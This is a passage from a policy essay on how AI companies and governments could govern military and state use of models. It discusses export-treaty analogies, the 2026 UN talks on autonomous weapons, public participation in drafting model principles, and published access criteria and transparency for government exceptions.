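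The hardest difference to deal with is that a model has a wider range of uses than a weapon. An exporter can tell roughly what a buyer wants missiles for, but an interior ministry that asks for a model to translate documents could also use it to sort through dissidents' messages. A licence would have to list permitted uses, because simply approving or refusing the model would allow both uses or neither. The treaty lets exporters request documents on the intended use, but these only record the buyer's promise, and someone would still need to check what the ministry did with the model.

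General-purpose models fit none of the present treaty's eight categories, so states would have to amend it or negotiate a new one to cover them.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2026, governments agreed to start writing international rules on lethal autonomous weapons, one of Anthropic's two subjects. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva and gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draw up an international instrument. They left open whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

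Countries bargained hard, even over the choice of verb. Some objected to "negotiate", and the conference settled on "elaborate", its president, Julien Thöni, told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Thöni expects the experts to work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which states may keep but should regulate.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. The Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots considered it "watered-down"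 and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate for binding rules.

Both descriptions seem fair. After more than ten years of discussion, the members have agreed to draft a text, but any government that opposes binding rules in 2028 will still be able to block them, as it was in 2026.

The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote, 154 to 3, so no single country could block it, but neither the United States nor Russia is a party to it. The weapons convention includes both countries and gives each a veto. Diplomats often have to choose between a strong treaty that the leading military powers don't join and a weak one that they do. A strong treaty on autonomous weapons may be more useful than it looks, because a supplier or an allied army might follow it even if the United States did not, but it would not bind the armies that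 are furthest ahead.

These talks still give people outside the United States more of a voice than Congress or Anthropic does. But governments speak for them there, and many of the people most exposed to autonomous weapons did not choose their governments.

The talks also cover little of what AI companies decide. UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A model that proposes targets for an officer to approve falls outside that definition, and so do surveillance and hacking. The experts will still be drafting text on autonomous weapons in 2028.

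### Letting the public write the rules

Abiri wants to go further than legislation and treaties. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to determine the principles that govern AI behavior. Anthropic publishes its principles and explains them at length. Abiri accepts that this makes the company transparent, but he doesn't accept that it makes the company legitimate, because publishing principles does not make the company answerable to the people they affect. A very thorough document may even do harm by making open political questions look settled.

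The one relevant experiment took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex, income and region, to contribute principles for a model. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with another trained on Anthropic's. The two sets of principles overlapped by roughly half, with more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility in the public's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did as well as the other on tests of language and reasoning.

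Abiri concludes that public participation is feasible and gives results that are different and in some respects better. He complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment.

The experiment supports the claim that it is feasible, but provides little evidence about government users. The participants, all American, wrote principles for an ordinary chatbot, and the tests measured social bias, not judgments about targeting or foreign intelligence. A panel that represented the people affected by military AI would have to include Iranians and Palestinians, and nobody has tried to assemble one. Nobody had authorised the 1,000 participants to decide for others, either, and the company they advised was free to ignore them.

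Abiri concedes much of this. He calls the right form "genuinely unsettled" and suggests several, such as public drafting of the principles, public bodies that interpret them in particular cases, and a legal duty on companies to train their models accordingly. None of these exists at scale. The legal duty matters most here, because without it a company could train its public models on those principles and its military models on something else.

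A smaller version might still help Congress. A representative panel that heard from soldiers, engineers and civil liberties lawyers could spend weeks on how much privacy Americans should give up for security, a question Anthropic and the Pentagon answered for everyone. Its members could discuss this without access to secrets. Congress would keep the authority to decide, and it would learn more about what people think once they have heard the arguments.

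### What companies could do in the meantime

All of this will take years, and companies are already choosing government customers. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel asks who sets the levels of access to advanced models, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those the companies turn away. Companies could answer these questions without waiting for a law.

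Developers could begin by publishing the criteria they use to admit governments. Good criteria would let the Polish defence ministry work out whether it qualifies and, if not, what it would have to change. Hurel objects that terms such as "trusted partner" are political labels used in place of technical ones. A company could instead define a few levels of access, such as testing a model, defending networks with it and using it in operations, and publish what each level permits, what security it requires and when it expires. Hurel draws similar rules from information security, where users normally get only the access their task needs, and only for a limited time.

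Companies could also publish a yearly list of the exceptions they make for governments. For each exception, the list might give the country, the kind of agency, the bans relaxed and whether the company can check compliance. The public could then learn what a government may do with a model without waiting for a lawsuit.

A company that refuses a government should give it written reasons and a chance to appeal to people who did not make the original decision. An appeal could correct factual errors, such as errors about who owns an agency's contractor or how well it protects its systems. It could not give the company the authority it lacks, since a panel that Anthropic appoints is still part of Anthropic. But it would make favouritism harder to hide, because the company would have to apply its criteria to a real case and explain the result.

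This would work better if several companies used the same criteria and terms. RUSI's commentary warns that, without a common standard, each company negotiates with Washington alone and is easier to pressure. Hurel expects formal standards to be slow and suggests that companies and governments first agree on minimum disclosure. Companies could share a disclosure rule and still decide separately whom to refuse, so the rule would not give a few of them a joint veto over an elected government.

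### How much has to stay secret?

Officials have good reasons to resist publishing some of this. An enemy who learns which model an army relies on can look for that model's weaknesses. A front company can arrange its ownership to stay below a published threshold. And the reason for refusing a government may come from an intelligence source that publication would expose.

These reasons justify withholding particular facts, but not the rules themselves. Arms sales involve secrets too, but members of the Arms Trade Treaty must keep records for at least ten years and report their exports and imports each year. They may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. AI companies could similarly publish categories of permitted use while keeping operations, methods and sometimes customers' names confidential. The California court described the Pentagon's permitted uses of Claude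 in a public ruling, which probably didn't help enemies, since competent ones already assume that the US military hacks.

Governments can handle their own access in much the same way. The EU's AI Act publicly states when the AI Office may demand information about a model or evaluate it, although the results may be confidential. Under the American framework, even the procedure is secret. Hurel accepts that some details will stay classified for national security reasons, but wants enough of each framework published for other governments to adapt it.

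A government allowed to omit security matters from its reports can use that right to hide any embarrassing sale, such as one to a brutal ally. Someone with a security clearance and no stake in the sale should therefore review what is withheld from the public. In the United States, the congressional intelligence committees could do this for exceptions to AI companies' rules, though that would do little to reassure a foreign government that had lost its access. A company that may not name a customer or explain a refusal can still publish how many exceptions it has granted and how many requests it has refused.
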